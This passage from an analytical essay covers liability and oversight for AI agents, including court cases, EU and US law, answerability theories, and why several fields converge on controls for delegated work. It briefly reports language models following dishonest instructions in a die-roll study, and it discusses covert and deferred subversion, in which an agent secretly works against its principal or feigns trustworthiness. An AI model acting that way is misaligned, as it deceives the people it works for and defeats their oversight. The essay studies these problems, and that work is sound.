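Treating the user as the principal can burden someone with little influence over the system. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that developers exert persistent and extensive influence, much of it hidden, over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. For example, The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that users may never see the settings that make a shopping agent favour its vendor's partners. Anat Lior has proposed strict liability for AI by analogy with an employer's liability, but *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that she also raised the problem of identifying the principal.

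*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes examining each stage at which people shaped the agent's behaviour. It compares the agent to a 15-year-old learning to drive in a parent's car. The parent cannot fully control the car from the passenger seat, but may be liable for owning it, for teaching the child badly, for lending it too soon or for failing to supervise. With an AI agent, the owner, teacher, lender and supervisor may be different companies.

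The objection is strongest for a consumer who asks an assistant to book a trip, and weaker for a purchasing company that chose its agent, set the spending limits and profits from the cheaper orders. The objection also conflates whom an injured outsider may sue with who finally bears the cost, and courts can separate the two. The cyclist can sue the employer without first establishing whether the driver, the van's manufacturer or a mechanic caused the crash, and the employer can then try to recover the money from whoever caused it. A similar rule for AI agents would protect outsiders, but the user would still bear the whole loss if the developer was insolvent or its contract excluded liability.

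### What courts have decided

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover completed travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

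Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

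The tribunal found Air Canada itself careless, so the decision does not establish that companies are liable without fault for AI agents. It is also a small-claims ruling, and the airline never explained its argument. But the argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are often liable for what their employees tell customers.

A German court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot's misrepresentations and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

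In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts that no person had reviewed. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led automated systems to trade at about 250 times the market price, in favour of the trading firm B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and argued that they rested on a mistake. The majority assessed the knowledge of the programmer who wrote B2C2's software. He had not set the extreme price to exploit a known mistake, so the contracts stood. This approach works for fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent that chooses a price no programmer specified.

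In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that AI screening software supplied by Workday discriminated against them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers using its software. Under this theory, the agent is the vendor, which has money and can appear in court, rather than the software. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated.

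On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that had barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site. Vaughn, in *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, reads the decision as making users liable for what their agents do. That reading goes too far if Enterprise DNA (2026) is right that the court sent the case back and left open whether users could be liable under the federal computer-access law. The dispute was about access to a website rather than who pays for a bad purchase.

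### The law in December 2026

The EU is about to make it easier for injured people to sue the producers of AI systems. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after that date. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, the directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including defects that arise when a system learns after release. A court can presume a defect if the producer withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.

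The directive protects individuals against injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover a company's lost profits, so it would not help a company whose agent bought the wrong bolts. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive with rules for fault-based claims, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Such claims therefore remain mostly a matter of national law.

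In the United States, liability for harm caused by AI agents remains mostly a matter of state law on negligence, products and contracts. California has added a rule specifically for AI. Since January 1, 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was also at fault. The law therefore rules out the excuse Air Canada seemed to be offering, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable.

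Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that a federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As of December 4 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would not override stronger state laws. Its liability rule would help an outsider harmed by a company's purchasing agent, but the company itself might not count as a third party.

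### The responsibility gap

Compensation does not settle who is to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be to blame for what some machines do. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. If a machine keeps learning, its manufacturer may be unable to predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of their actions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem for regulators, whose rules assume that the people in a regulated business control the technology they use.

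One reply is that someone chose to use an unpredictable machine and can answer for that choice. A company that lets an untested agent spend its money is careless even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. This reply explains who is responsible when the choice was careless, but not when the company tested the agent thoroughly, set sensible limits and still caused harm.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to specify what people must do to remain responsible. They set two conditions:

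- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

To meet the first condition, a purchasing agent would have to, for example, stop choosing the cheapest bolts if the company began to care more about strength. An agent that keeps favouring the vendor's commercial partners is responding to the vendor's reasons instead of the company's. The second condition may fail because the purchasing manager knows what the bolts are for but not how the model reads drawings, while the vendor's engineers know the reverse. Tracing becomes harder still when agents create other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that they can do this without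 anyone registering the new agents or recording what authority each one acts under.

### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues try to close the gap by separating answerability from blame. A person answerable for a harm owes an explanation to those with standing to ask for it, such as a student whom an AI secretary kept turning away. The answerable person may justify what happened, admit a fault but offer an excuse, or show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these applies, she can apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

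They call this answerability strict because it does not depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The manager may have had no chance to stop this order, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against bad orders in general. That is enough for her to owe an explanation, though perhaps not enough to blame her.

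The four kinds of failure that Baum and colleagues distinguish also show who else must answer. The principal answers for failures of specification and inspection, and the provider for failures of translation and compliance. The provider also answers for a failed inspection if its records were too poor to examine. On this account, the principal and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

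Moral luck makes this seem unfair. Suppose two managers give their agents the same instructions, and both forget to mention that scanned drawings are hard to read. One agent misreads a scanned drawing and stops an assembly line, while the other never receives one. Only the first manager has to explain what went wrong. Baum and colleagues reply that bad luck does not put her at fault, because she can still show that her instructions were reasonable. Even if this clears her of blame, she still bears the burden of an investigation, which may take weeks of her time and damage her reputation. Her employer could reduce the unfairness by judging both managers' instructions by the same standard, whether or not harm followed.

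Another objection is that written instructions and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. A manager may sign off a monthly report without reading it, and the paperwork will look the same. Baum and colleagues accept this risk, but argue that their requirements make the illusion easier to detect and that people who follow the procedure only for show are still answerable. That is true, but the same paperwork is also the manager's best evidence when she has to justify herself, so checks done only for show can still protect her from blame. Whoever asks her for an explanation needs independent evidence, such as whether she noticed faulty orders planted among the real ones.

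Their account deals with a single human principal and leaves institutions for later work, so a company has to name a person who will answer for the agent. It also does not determine who must pay an injured customer, who is entitled to more than an honest explanation.

### Whether people cheat more through an agent

So far the principal has wanted honest work. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested whether delegation makes people less honest in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). In their main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others instructed a machine in one of three ways:

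| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | about 75% |
| Chose the data that trained the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 12–16% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly stating a lie. This was true whether they had to delegate or could choose whether to. However, when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently request more cheating from AI models than from human agents.

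Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions roughly 25% to 40% of the time, while language models did so roughly 60% to 95% of the time. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance with such instructions more than a general appeal to honesty did, but usually did not eliminate it.

The stakes were small and the models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to a manager using a current purchasing agent. The effect of vague instructions is easier to generalise, because it depends on people rather than a particular model. A manager who tells an agent only to "maximise savings" may welcome it when the agent tells a supplier a lie she would never have told herself. If the supplier could recover its loss only by proving that she asked for the lie, she would benefit from being vague. Liability without fault removes that advantage in claims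 for compensation, but many criminal offences still require proof of intent.

### One bad purchase order

Suppose the purchasing company's agent misreads a scanned drawing and orders 400 boxes of bolts that are too weak for the company's machines. The supplier delivers exactly what the agent ordered and charges $4,800. The company resells the bolts for $800 but loses $20,000 because its assembly line stops for a day. Its total loss is $24,000.

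The supplier can almost certainly keep its $4,800. The agent had authority to buy bolts, and even if the company had privately forbidden this grade, the supplier could probably rely on apparent authority. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that the contract-law doctrine of mistake might apply when an agent departs from its instructions. But under US law, a company that made a mistake the supplier didn't share can usually escape the contract only if the supplier had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. The supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for ordinary bolts, though it might have if the order had been for 400,000 boxes.

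If a weak bolt in one of the company's products breaks and injures a customer, the company may be liable as the manufacturer. It cannot avoid liability by pointing out that software chose the bolts.

Whether the vendor should contribute depends on where the process failed, which the company can learn from the records:

| What the records show | Kind of failure | Who must explain it |
|---|---|---|
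| The company never told the agent what strength it needed. | Specification | The purchasing manager |
| The company specified the strength, but the vendor's software dropped that line before it reached the agent. | Translation | The vendor |
| The agent received the line and ordered weaker bolts anyway. | Compliance | The vendor |
| The agent had made the same mistake twice before, and nobody had noticed. | Inspection | The manager, or the vendor if its log left out the strength |

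In the second and third cases, the manager still has to explain to the production team why she relied on this agent, but she may have had a good reason.

The party at fault may not bear the full loss. Suppose the vendor's contract limits its liability to a year's fees, or $12,000, and excludes losses from stopped production. Even if the vendor caused the whole problem, the company can recover only the $4,000 it lost on the bolts. If it wants the vendor to cover stopped production too, it has to negotiate that before an order goes wrong. At one such stoppage every two years, or every 24,000 orders, the extra cover would cost the vendor about 83 cents an order, and passing that on would nearly double the agent's current price of $1 an order.

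## Why the five fields propose similar solutions

An economist, a lawyer, a manager, an engineer and a philosopher would give the purchasing company advice that partly overlaps. Each would settle some things before the agent starts work and examine others after it finishes. Five solutions recur, with gaps:

| Solution | Economics | Law | Management | Formal methods | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
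| State the purpose | None: the agent gets a reward instead of a reason | Implied authority to do what the task reasonably requires | Objectives and mission command | None: a machine checks conditions, whatever they are for | Purposes in a normative agenda |
| Set limits beforehand | Caps on permitted actions | Limits on authority, which may not bind outsiders | Budgets and rules, though stewardship theory favours fewer | Least privilege and monitors | Authorisation boundaries, and decisions a person must keep |
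| Review the work later | Audits backed by penalties | The duty to account | After-action reviews, kept apart from penalties | Trace checking | Inspection, then a revised agenda |
| Escalate | A report of a bad result triggers an inspection | The duty to report important facts | Management by exception and the stop cord | A monitor halts the program, but no person has to decide anything | Escalation triggers |
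| Have someone answer | Whoever can prevent the harm or pay for it | The principal, often without fault | The manager who delegated the work | None: a log shows only which rule failed | The principal or the provider, even without fault |

Three of the table's 25 cells are empty, and some of the solutions in the others are only loosely similar. For example, an auditor who can impose fines and an officer who leads an open discussion both review finished work, but soldiers would say less in the discussion if the auditor were present. The table also leaves out solutions that only one or two fields use, such as bonuses and mathematical proofs.

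### Four explanations

The agreement could have four causes, and each predicts something different.

- **A shared problem.** Anyone who delegates work out of sight may have only a few options. If so, people who had no contact with each other should have reached the same solutions. A solution should also fail in every field once the condition it depends on no longer holds.
- **Borrowing.** If the fields copied each other, matches should appear after they came into contact, and the borrowed ideas should bring the lender's vocabulary and assumptions with them.
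- **Loose descriptions.** "Set limits beforehand and review the result" also describes baking bread, since a baker sets the oven temperature and tastes the loaf. Matches that depend on such general wording should disappear when someone states the solutions precisely enough to act on.
- **Selective listing.** People who look for matches tend to notice them and pass over everything else. A list of solutions drawn up before the comparison should contain fewer matches.

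More than one of these explanations can be true, and each would weaken the evidence for a shared problem by a different amount. Suppose a field has a 50% chance of adopting a given solution by luck, but is certain to adopt it if the problem requires it. Agreement among five independent fields is 32 times as likely if the problem requires the solution as it is by luck. If three of the fields copied the other two, the figure falls from 32 to 4. If the description is so loose that any field has a 95% chance of fitting it, the figure is only about 1.3. With the original 50% chance, someone who compares 20 solutions has a 47% chance of finding at least one that all five fields adopted by luck.

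Anthropologists know the difficulty with copying as Galton's problem. Edward Tylor had compared the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and argued that customs which often occurred together must be connected. The statistician Francis Galton, in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889), asked how many of these peoples were independent, since several might have taken their customs from a common source. To answer this, researchers have to trace each case to its origin and count origins instead of cases.

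### Where agency theory came from

In 1973, Stephen Ross, a young economist, and Barry Mitnick, a doctoral student in political science, each proposed a general theory of agency. Both were at the University of Pennsylvania, so they may not have reached the idea independently. Their case may therefore be weaker evidence for what historians of science often infer from double discoveries, that the idea was likely to be found around that time.

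In *Origin of the Theory of Agency* (2006), Mitnick maintains that he and Ross developed their theories independently. Mitnick began his paper in the autumn of 1972, and Ross presented his that December. Early in 1973, one of Mitnick's teachers heard his topic and told him to talk to Ross, who had recently given a talk on what he also called the theory of agency. Mitnick says he read Ross's paper only after it was published in May. Mitnick has a stake in this history, but the sociologist Susan Shapiro also concluded in 2005 that the two theories had apparently arisen independently.

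Even if neither copied the other, Mitnick's sources connect several of the five fields. He had studied the law of agency, which helped give the theory its name. He drew on two sources from management, Chester Barnard's idea that workers accept orders within a certain zone and Herbert Simon's work on employment. He also drew on the economist Armen Alchian, who observed in 1965 that owners have to pay to detect and police what managers do, so they are better off tolerating some misconduct. Mitnick realised that this was true of agents in general.

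Ross and Mitnick came closest in this history to discovering the same problem independently, but they also proposed different solutions. Ross looked for a payment scheme that would lead the agent to do what the principal wanted. Mitnick argued that perfect obedience is usually not worth what it takes to achieve, and that societies develop institutions and norms to cope with imperfect obedience. They also disagreed about what Ross called the "ice cream cone problem", in which an agent has to choose for a principal without knowing the principal's tastes. Ross thought the agent could not solve it without more information about those tastes, while Mitnick thought social norms often supply that information.

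Jensen and Meckling's theory of the firm has similar origins. Gindis recounts in *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition* that they finished a first draft in mid-1973 and presented it to colleagues at the University of Rochester early in 1974. The colleagues accused them of plagiarising Alchian, who had made similar arguments at a 1968 symposium that Jensen and Meckling both attended. Gindis thinks the charge overlooked what was new, especially their detailed account of agency costs. Another colleague, George Benston, objected that accountants had discussed the same problem for decades under the name "stewardship".

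### From economics to law schools

Economists then taught the theory to lawyers. In 1971, the law professor Henry Manne began running summer economics courses for other law professors, with Alchian and his collaborator Harold Demsetz as the main teachers of economic principles. Manne later set up a centre that also trained federal judges. Meckling and later Jensen taught on one of Manne's advanced courses (Gindis, *Jensen and Meckling's Definition of the Firm*, published version, 2020). The opening extracts in a 1980 reader for teachers of corporate law included one from their paper. By the end of the 1980s, many American corporate lawyers used Jensen and Meckling's description of a company as a "nexus" of contracts between individuals.

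Alchian therefore influenced three lines of work that can look separate. Mitnick generalised one of his remarks, Jensen and Meckling had heard his arguments, and law professors learned economics from him. So when Easterbrook and Fischel describe the duty of loyalty as a contract term that reduces agency costs, their agreement with economists does not independently confirm the economists' theory.

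Borrowing from economics cannot explain the duty itself, because an English court made a trustee give up a lease in *Keech v Sandford* 250 years before Jensen and Meckling published their paper. Lawyers later adopted economists' new explanation of the duty, but the duty was old enough for economists to have learned from it.

Management gave ideas to other fields and took ideas from them. According to Mitnick, agency theory became prominent in management research only after a 1989 article by Kathleen Eisenhardt, which relied mainly on the economists' version. Management by exception and management by objectives are much older than that article. Barnard's ideas reached agency theory through Mitnick, so part of what management researchers adopted in the 1980s resembled what their own field had taught in the 1930s.

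### The contract metaphor in computing

Some of the similarity is deliberate, because computer scientists have openly borrowed from business. In 1980 Reid Smith published the contract net protocol, in which one program announces a task, takes bids from others, and awards a contract. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed security rules for commercial computers, modelled on accounting practice. One rule was that no single employee should control every step of a transaction.

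Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract", which he developed in the mid-1980s, took its metaphor from commerce but its logic from Tony Hoare's 1969 work, which did not depend on any commercial comparison. Meyer treated a piece of software as a supplier and the code that calls it as a client. The client must meet a precondition, and the supplier must then guarantee a postcondition. The metaphor gave programmers a familiar way to think about existing mathematics.

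Economists and programmers also mean different things by "contract". Economists study contracts because parties cannot write down everything that matters, while programmers find them useful because a machine can check every clause. A supplier who breaks a commercial contract may owe compensation, but a program that breaks a software contract has a bug for someone to fix. If the purchasing company asked for a "contract" with its agent, a lawyer would write terms that set out what is owed after a breach, and an engineer would write conditions that a machine can check.

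### Solutions older than the theories

Some of these similar solutions are too old to have come from economics. The Babylonian laws of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BC, include rules for merchants who sent agents on trading journeys. An agent who returned money had to get a receipt for it to be credited to him. If he falsely denied receiving money from the merchant, he owed three times the amount. If an enemy robbed him on the road, he owed nothing if he swore that it had happened.

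These merchants could not watch their agents either, so they relied on records, later review and penalties, and they excused agents for losses caused by bad luck. This is good evidence that the problem itself tends to lead people to such solutions. But later legal systems did not necessarily all find them independently, because courts often inherit rules from older courts.

Similar problems have also led to different solutions. The economic historian Avner Greif compared two groups of medieval merchants who employed agents overseas. He argues that the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century shared news about their agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member of the group, while Genoese merchants in the following century relied more on courts. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this contrast, arguing that the Maghribi traders used courts too. If Greif is right, long-distance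 merchants needed some way to deal with dishonest agents, but that need did not determine which one they used.

### When agreement counts as evidence

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, set out when agreement between different methods should increase our confidence. He called a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of reaching it. To test for robustness, researchers:

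1. examine several independent ways of deriving or measuring something;
2. look for what stays the same across them;
3. work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on;
4. explain the cases where it breaks down.

If m independent methods each have a probability p of being wrong, the probability that all of them are wrong is pᵐ, which is about 0.03% for five methods that are each wrong 20% of the time. But if all five share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all five are wrong if it is, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 10%, no matter how many more methods that share the assumption agree with them. Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly believe that their methods are independent.

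Fields that use different materials are not necessarily independent. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish methods that rest on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods that are probabilistically independent, and argue that the first kind of independence is not enough. For example, courts work from cases and economists from mathematical models, but both may have started from the ordinary business practice of keeping accounts. Economists would then be likely to model audits, and courts to demand accounts, whether or not the problem required either.

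Agreement among economic models calls for similar caution. Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that a well-known defence of relying on agreement among scientific models requires a kind of independence that is not feasible. If a dozen principal–agent models all assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, their agreement gives little reassurance about an agent that finds an action nobody considered.

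Jonah Schupbach suggests the more practical approach of looking for evidence that rules out a specific rival explanation. Hammurabi's laws rule out the claim that lawyers learned from modern economists to demand accounts. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of this approach when the evidence consists of theoretical models, but the evidence here is historical.

*Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, an article on a personal website, shows how easily people can overestimate the independence of similar solutions. It argues that researchers in human-machine teamwork, AI alignment, and safety engineering have designed similar agreements between people and autonomous systems without citing each other. It concludes that the agreements are similar because the researchers face similar problems.

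Missing citations are weak evidence of independence, because people can draw on a common source without citing it. The article reports that Anthropic's specification compares its model to an employee on loan from a staffing agency, so at least one of the three groups was thinking about ordinary employment. According to the article, one group relies on shared understanding to enforce its agreements, another mainly on training, and the third on formal verification and monitoring. The groups agree that an autonomous system needs rules, but not on how to make it follow them.

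### How much the question itself decides

Part of the agreement follows from the way the problem is defined. If nobody can supervise the agent while it works, a person can control it only before it starts or after it finishes. They can state a purpose and set limits beforehand, then review the work and hold someone accountable for it afterward. Escalation is the exception, because it brings a person back during the task, but only under conditions set in advance. Fields that accept the same restriction will therefore agree about when to exercise control, whatever else they disagree about.

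The restriction does not determine what the principal does at those times. Before handing over its orders, the purchasing company could state a purpose, but it could also test ten agents, demand a deposit from the vendor or offer a bonus. It could do any of these and still leave the agent alone.

Baum and colleagues find that Sheridan's supervisor, Drucker's manager and the economists' principal all shift their effort to before and after the task, and make the best case for treating this timing as a real discovery.

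Baum and colleagues combine useful parts of each tradition with their own normative agenda, and they point out where each tradition fits AI agents badly. Sheridan, for instance, dealt with physical processes in which it is clear whether something has gone wrong. Combining traditions in this way is a sound approach to designing a system of oversight, and it would be sound even if every tradition had copied the others. But the philosophy column of the table cannot count as a separate discovery, since much of it comes from the management and economics columns.

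Baum and colleagues also observe that three recent accounts of human oversight have arrived at the idea of exercising control in advance. But Baum and Laux, two of the paper's four authors, wrote one of the three, so at most two could independently support their view.

### Removing one assumption at a time

The solutions discussed so far assume that the agent has interests, that someone can check the work, and that someone can enforce limits. If the fields share a problem, removing one of these conditions should cause similar failures in all of them.

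| If this is no longer true | Economics | Law | Management | Formal methods | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has interests | Promised bonuses and fines fail, but caps still work | The agent has nothing to fear, but its principal can still pay | Appeals to pride and ambition fail | Nothing changes | Blaming the agent makes little sense, but its principal can still answer |
| Someone can check the work | Audits and pay for results fail, but caps still work | Claims fail for lack of evidence, unless a court presumes against whoever should have kept it | Reviews fail | Trace checking fails, but a proof completed beforehand still holds | Inspection fails, and nobody knows how to revise the agenda |
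| Someone can enforce limits | Caps fail | Courts can still treat the act as void or punish it | Rules work only if subordinates accept them | Monitors fail | Boundaries have no effect unless the agent respects them |

The fields do not all depend on the agent's interests in the same way, so only some of their solutions would fail for an agent that had none. Formal methods do not depend on interests at all. In economics, promised bonuses would stop working, but spending caps would still work because they require only that the agent's choices follow some pattern. The law could not deter such an agent, but it could still make a company pay.

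Every field uses the result of a check to decide what to do next. When nobody can check the work, economists can no longer base a bonus on results, courts cannot easily award damages, managers do not know what to change, and philosophers have no basis for revising an agenda. The same missing information disables several solutions at once, which is the strongest sign that the fields share a problem.

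Two kinds of solution still work when nobody can check what the agent did, because they restrict what it can do in the first place. A cap limits the agent's spending, and a proof about a fixed program holds without later inspection.

If the company cannot enforce its limits, both the economists' caps and the engineers' monitors fail. The law can still void an order or punish the buyer who placed it, but an AI agent has nothing to lose from punishment. With an AI agent, the company has to rely on telling suppliers about the limit or holding the vendor responsible.

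### Whether AI delegation has the same structure

Rauba and colleagues claim that the core difficulties of delegating to AI agents are "structurally equivalent" to agency loss in economics. They give two conditions for this loss, hidden information and conflicting goals. They also argue that AI safety researchers have invented unnecessary names for familiar problems. They classify "covert subversion", in which an agent secretly works against its principal, as hidden action. They classify "deferred subversion", in which an agent behaves well to gain trust and abuses it later, as adverse selection, because the agent is hiding what kind of agent it is.

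The comparison is useful because identifying the type of problem suggests remedies to consider, such as audits for hidden action and screening for adverse selection. Some calculations also apply unchanged in more than one field. For example, the rule for the smallest bonus that makes a miner work hard also gives the smallest training reward that makes thorough searching worthwhile for a model.

Rauba and colleagues' case is much stronger for hidden information than for conflicting goals. A principal lacks information about an AI agent whether or not the agent has goals. They answer the objection that AI agents may not be rational by arguing that developers train these agents to optimise an objective, so the economists' assumption of rationality may suit them better than it suits people. But training a model with a score does not guarantee that the finished model pursues that score, or pursues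 anything consistently.

Economists separate their two problems by whether they arise before or after the contract. A seller hides a car's faults before the sale, and an employee stops working hard after being hired. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with an AI agent would be, and suggest treating a model's public release as the equivalent date. Suppose a vendor updates the purchasing agent every month. If the agent hides a weakness while the company tests June's version, it does so before the June release but after the May one. The company could call this either problem, and might choose a different remedy depending on the name. It would do better to ask directly whether it needs a harder test or a later audit.

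### Where the solutions conflict

If the problem forced every field to the same solutions, the company could combine their advice without much trouble. Some of the advice conflicts.

Suppose a supplier offers a company's human buyer a secret $2,000 commission. An economist might suggest that the company pay him $2,100 to report it, so that he earns more by being honest. A lawyer would reply that the buyer already owes the company his loyalty. Paying him for honesty implies that he may choose whether to provide it, and his legal duty gives him no such choice.

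Using both a payment and an obligation may work less well than using one. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, lateness there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine, perhaps because parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy. A larger fine might well have reduced lateness, but the study shows that a payment can weaken an obligation instead of adding to it. This effect is unlikely in an AI agent, though it could occur in the people who review its orders.

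Economists attach penalties to audits, while managers keep penalties out of after-action reviews. Kaplow and Shavell's proposal to lower penalties for self-reported violations only partly reconciles the two approaches, so a company that wants both deterrence and open discussion may still need two procedures.

An economist's model of a spending cap usually includes only a principal and an agent, while the legal doctrine of apparent authority protects the supplier at the principal's expense. This conflict arises partly because economists and managers usually advise the principal, whereas a court has to be fair to everyone the agent deals with.

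If the assembly line needs a $6,000 order to keep running, placing the order serves a manager's stated purpose but exceeds an engineer's $5,000 limit. The company has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority.

These conflicts also suggest that loose description doesn't fully explain the similarity. Bonuses and duties can both be described as "making the agent act for the principal", but that description leaves out a choice the company has to make. The fields agree less on loyalty and review when their solutions are stated more exactly. They match more closely on limits, where an economist's cap and an engineer's monitor serve the same purpose and fail for the same reason.

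### A law or a pattern

Changkun Ou's self-published *An Unverifiable World* (2026) considers a broader form of the question. Ou argues that people in very different fields respond in similar ways when they have to act without being able to verify that they are right. The book starts from a rough formula:

risk ≈ probability of failure × cost of failure.

Ou then describes eight ways to manage that risk. People can measure a substitute for what they care about, prove something about a small part of the problem, bring in an outside judge, or combine several independent judgements. They can also check where they will learn most, state honestly how likely failure is, limit the damage, or keep records for checking later. Ou suggests that each addresses a different part of the problem and that these may be the only eight.

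Ou argues that this is a law partly from cases of independent discovery, such as Newton and Leibniz both inventing calculus, and partly from a precedent in physics. Liquids and magnets are made of different things, but near certain critical points the same numbers describe their behaviour. Physicists can explain this by showing that only a few general features, such as symmetry and dimension, affect behaviour there. Delegation might similarly depend on a few features that a trader's agent and a language model share.

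Ou gives at least as much weight to the case against. The fields share mathematics, borrow from each other, and are all products of human minds. The eight categories may be flexible enough to fit almost anything, and an author looking for agreement may have overlooked counterexamples. Ou also applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test that a real pattern should help people predict something new, and acknowledges that the eight categories have mainly organised responses already known. Ou therefore calls the convergence a conjecture rather than a law.

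That caution is justified, because Ou's eight responses match the table's five solutions poorly. Limits correspond to limiting the damage, later review to keeping records, and escalation to bringing in an outside judge, but stating a purpose and making someone answerable have no clear counterpart in Ou's list. The two lists share only three of their ten distinct entries. If the problem determined a fixed set of responses, two attempts to list them should agree more closely. However, Ou's list also covers fields such as mathematics, where there may be no agent to instruct or hold responsible.

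Another difficulty is that bonuses look like a ninth response, since they reduce the probability of failure by changing what the agent has reason to do. You could classify a bonus as a substitute measure, because the principal usually pays for something measurable. But if the categories are broad enough to include bonuses, it is hard to imagine a counterexample.

Ou thinks that settling the question would take a formal model of someone acting without verification, and a proof that the best strategy consists of exactly these responses. Ou knows of no such model. The closest theorem Ou can find, "no free lunch", is only weak evidence against a pattern in delegation. It shows that no method of optimisation is best when averaged over all possible problems, but delegation is just one kind of problem. Narrower proofs do exist. For example, Schneider proved a limit that applies in any field that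 relies on a monitor which can only halt a program, whatever terms the field uses.

Researchers could also test the conjecture by describing a new delegation problem to lawyers, economists, managers, engineers and philosophers who have not read each other's work, and asking each for a detailed solution. Other people who did not know which field each solution came from would then sort the solutions into categories fixed beforehand. This would prevent selective listing and expose loose descriptions. The experiment would not fully solve Galton's problem, because all the participants would have grown up in societies that already had managers, courts and accountants.
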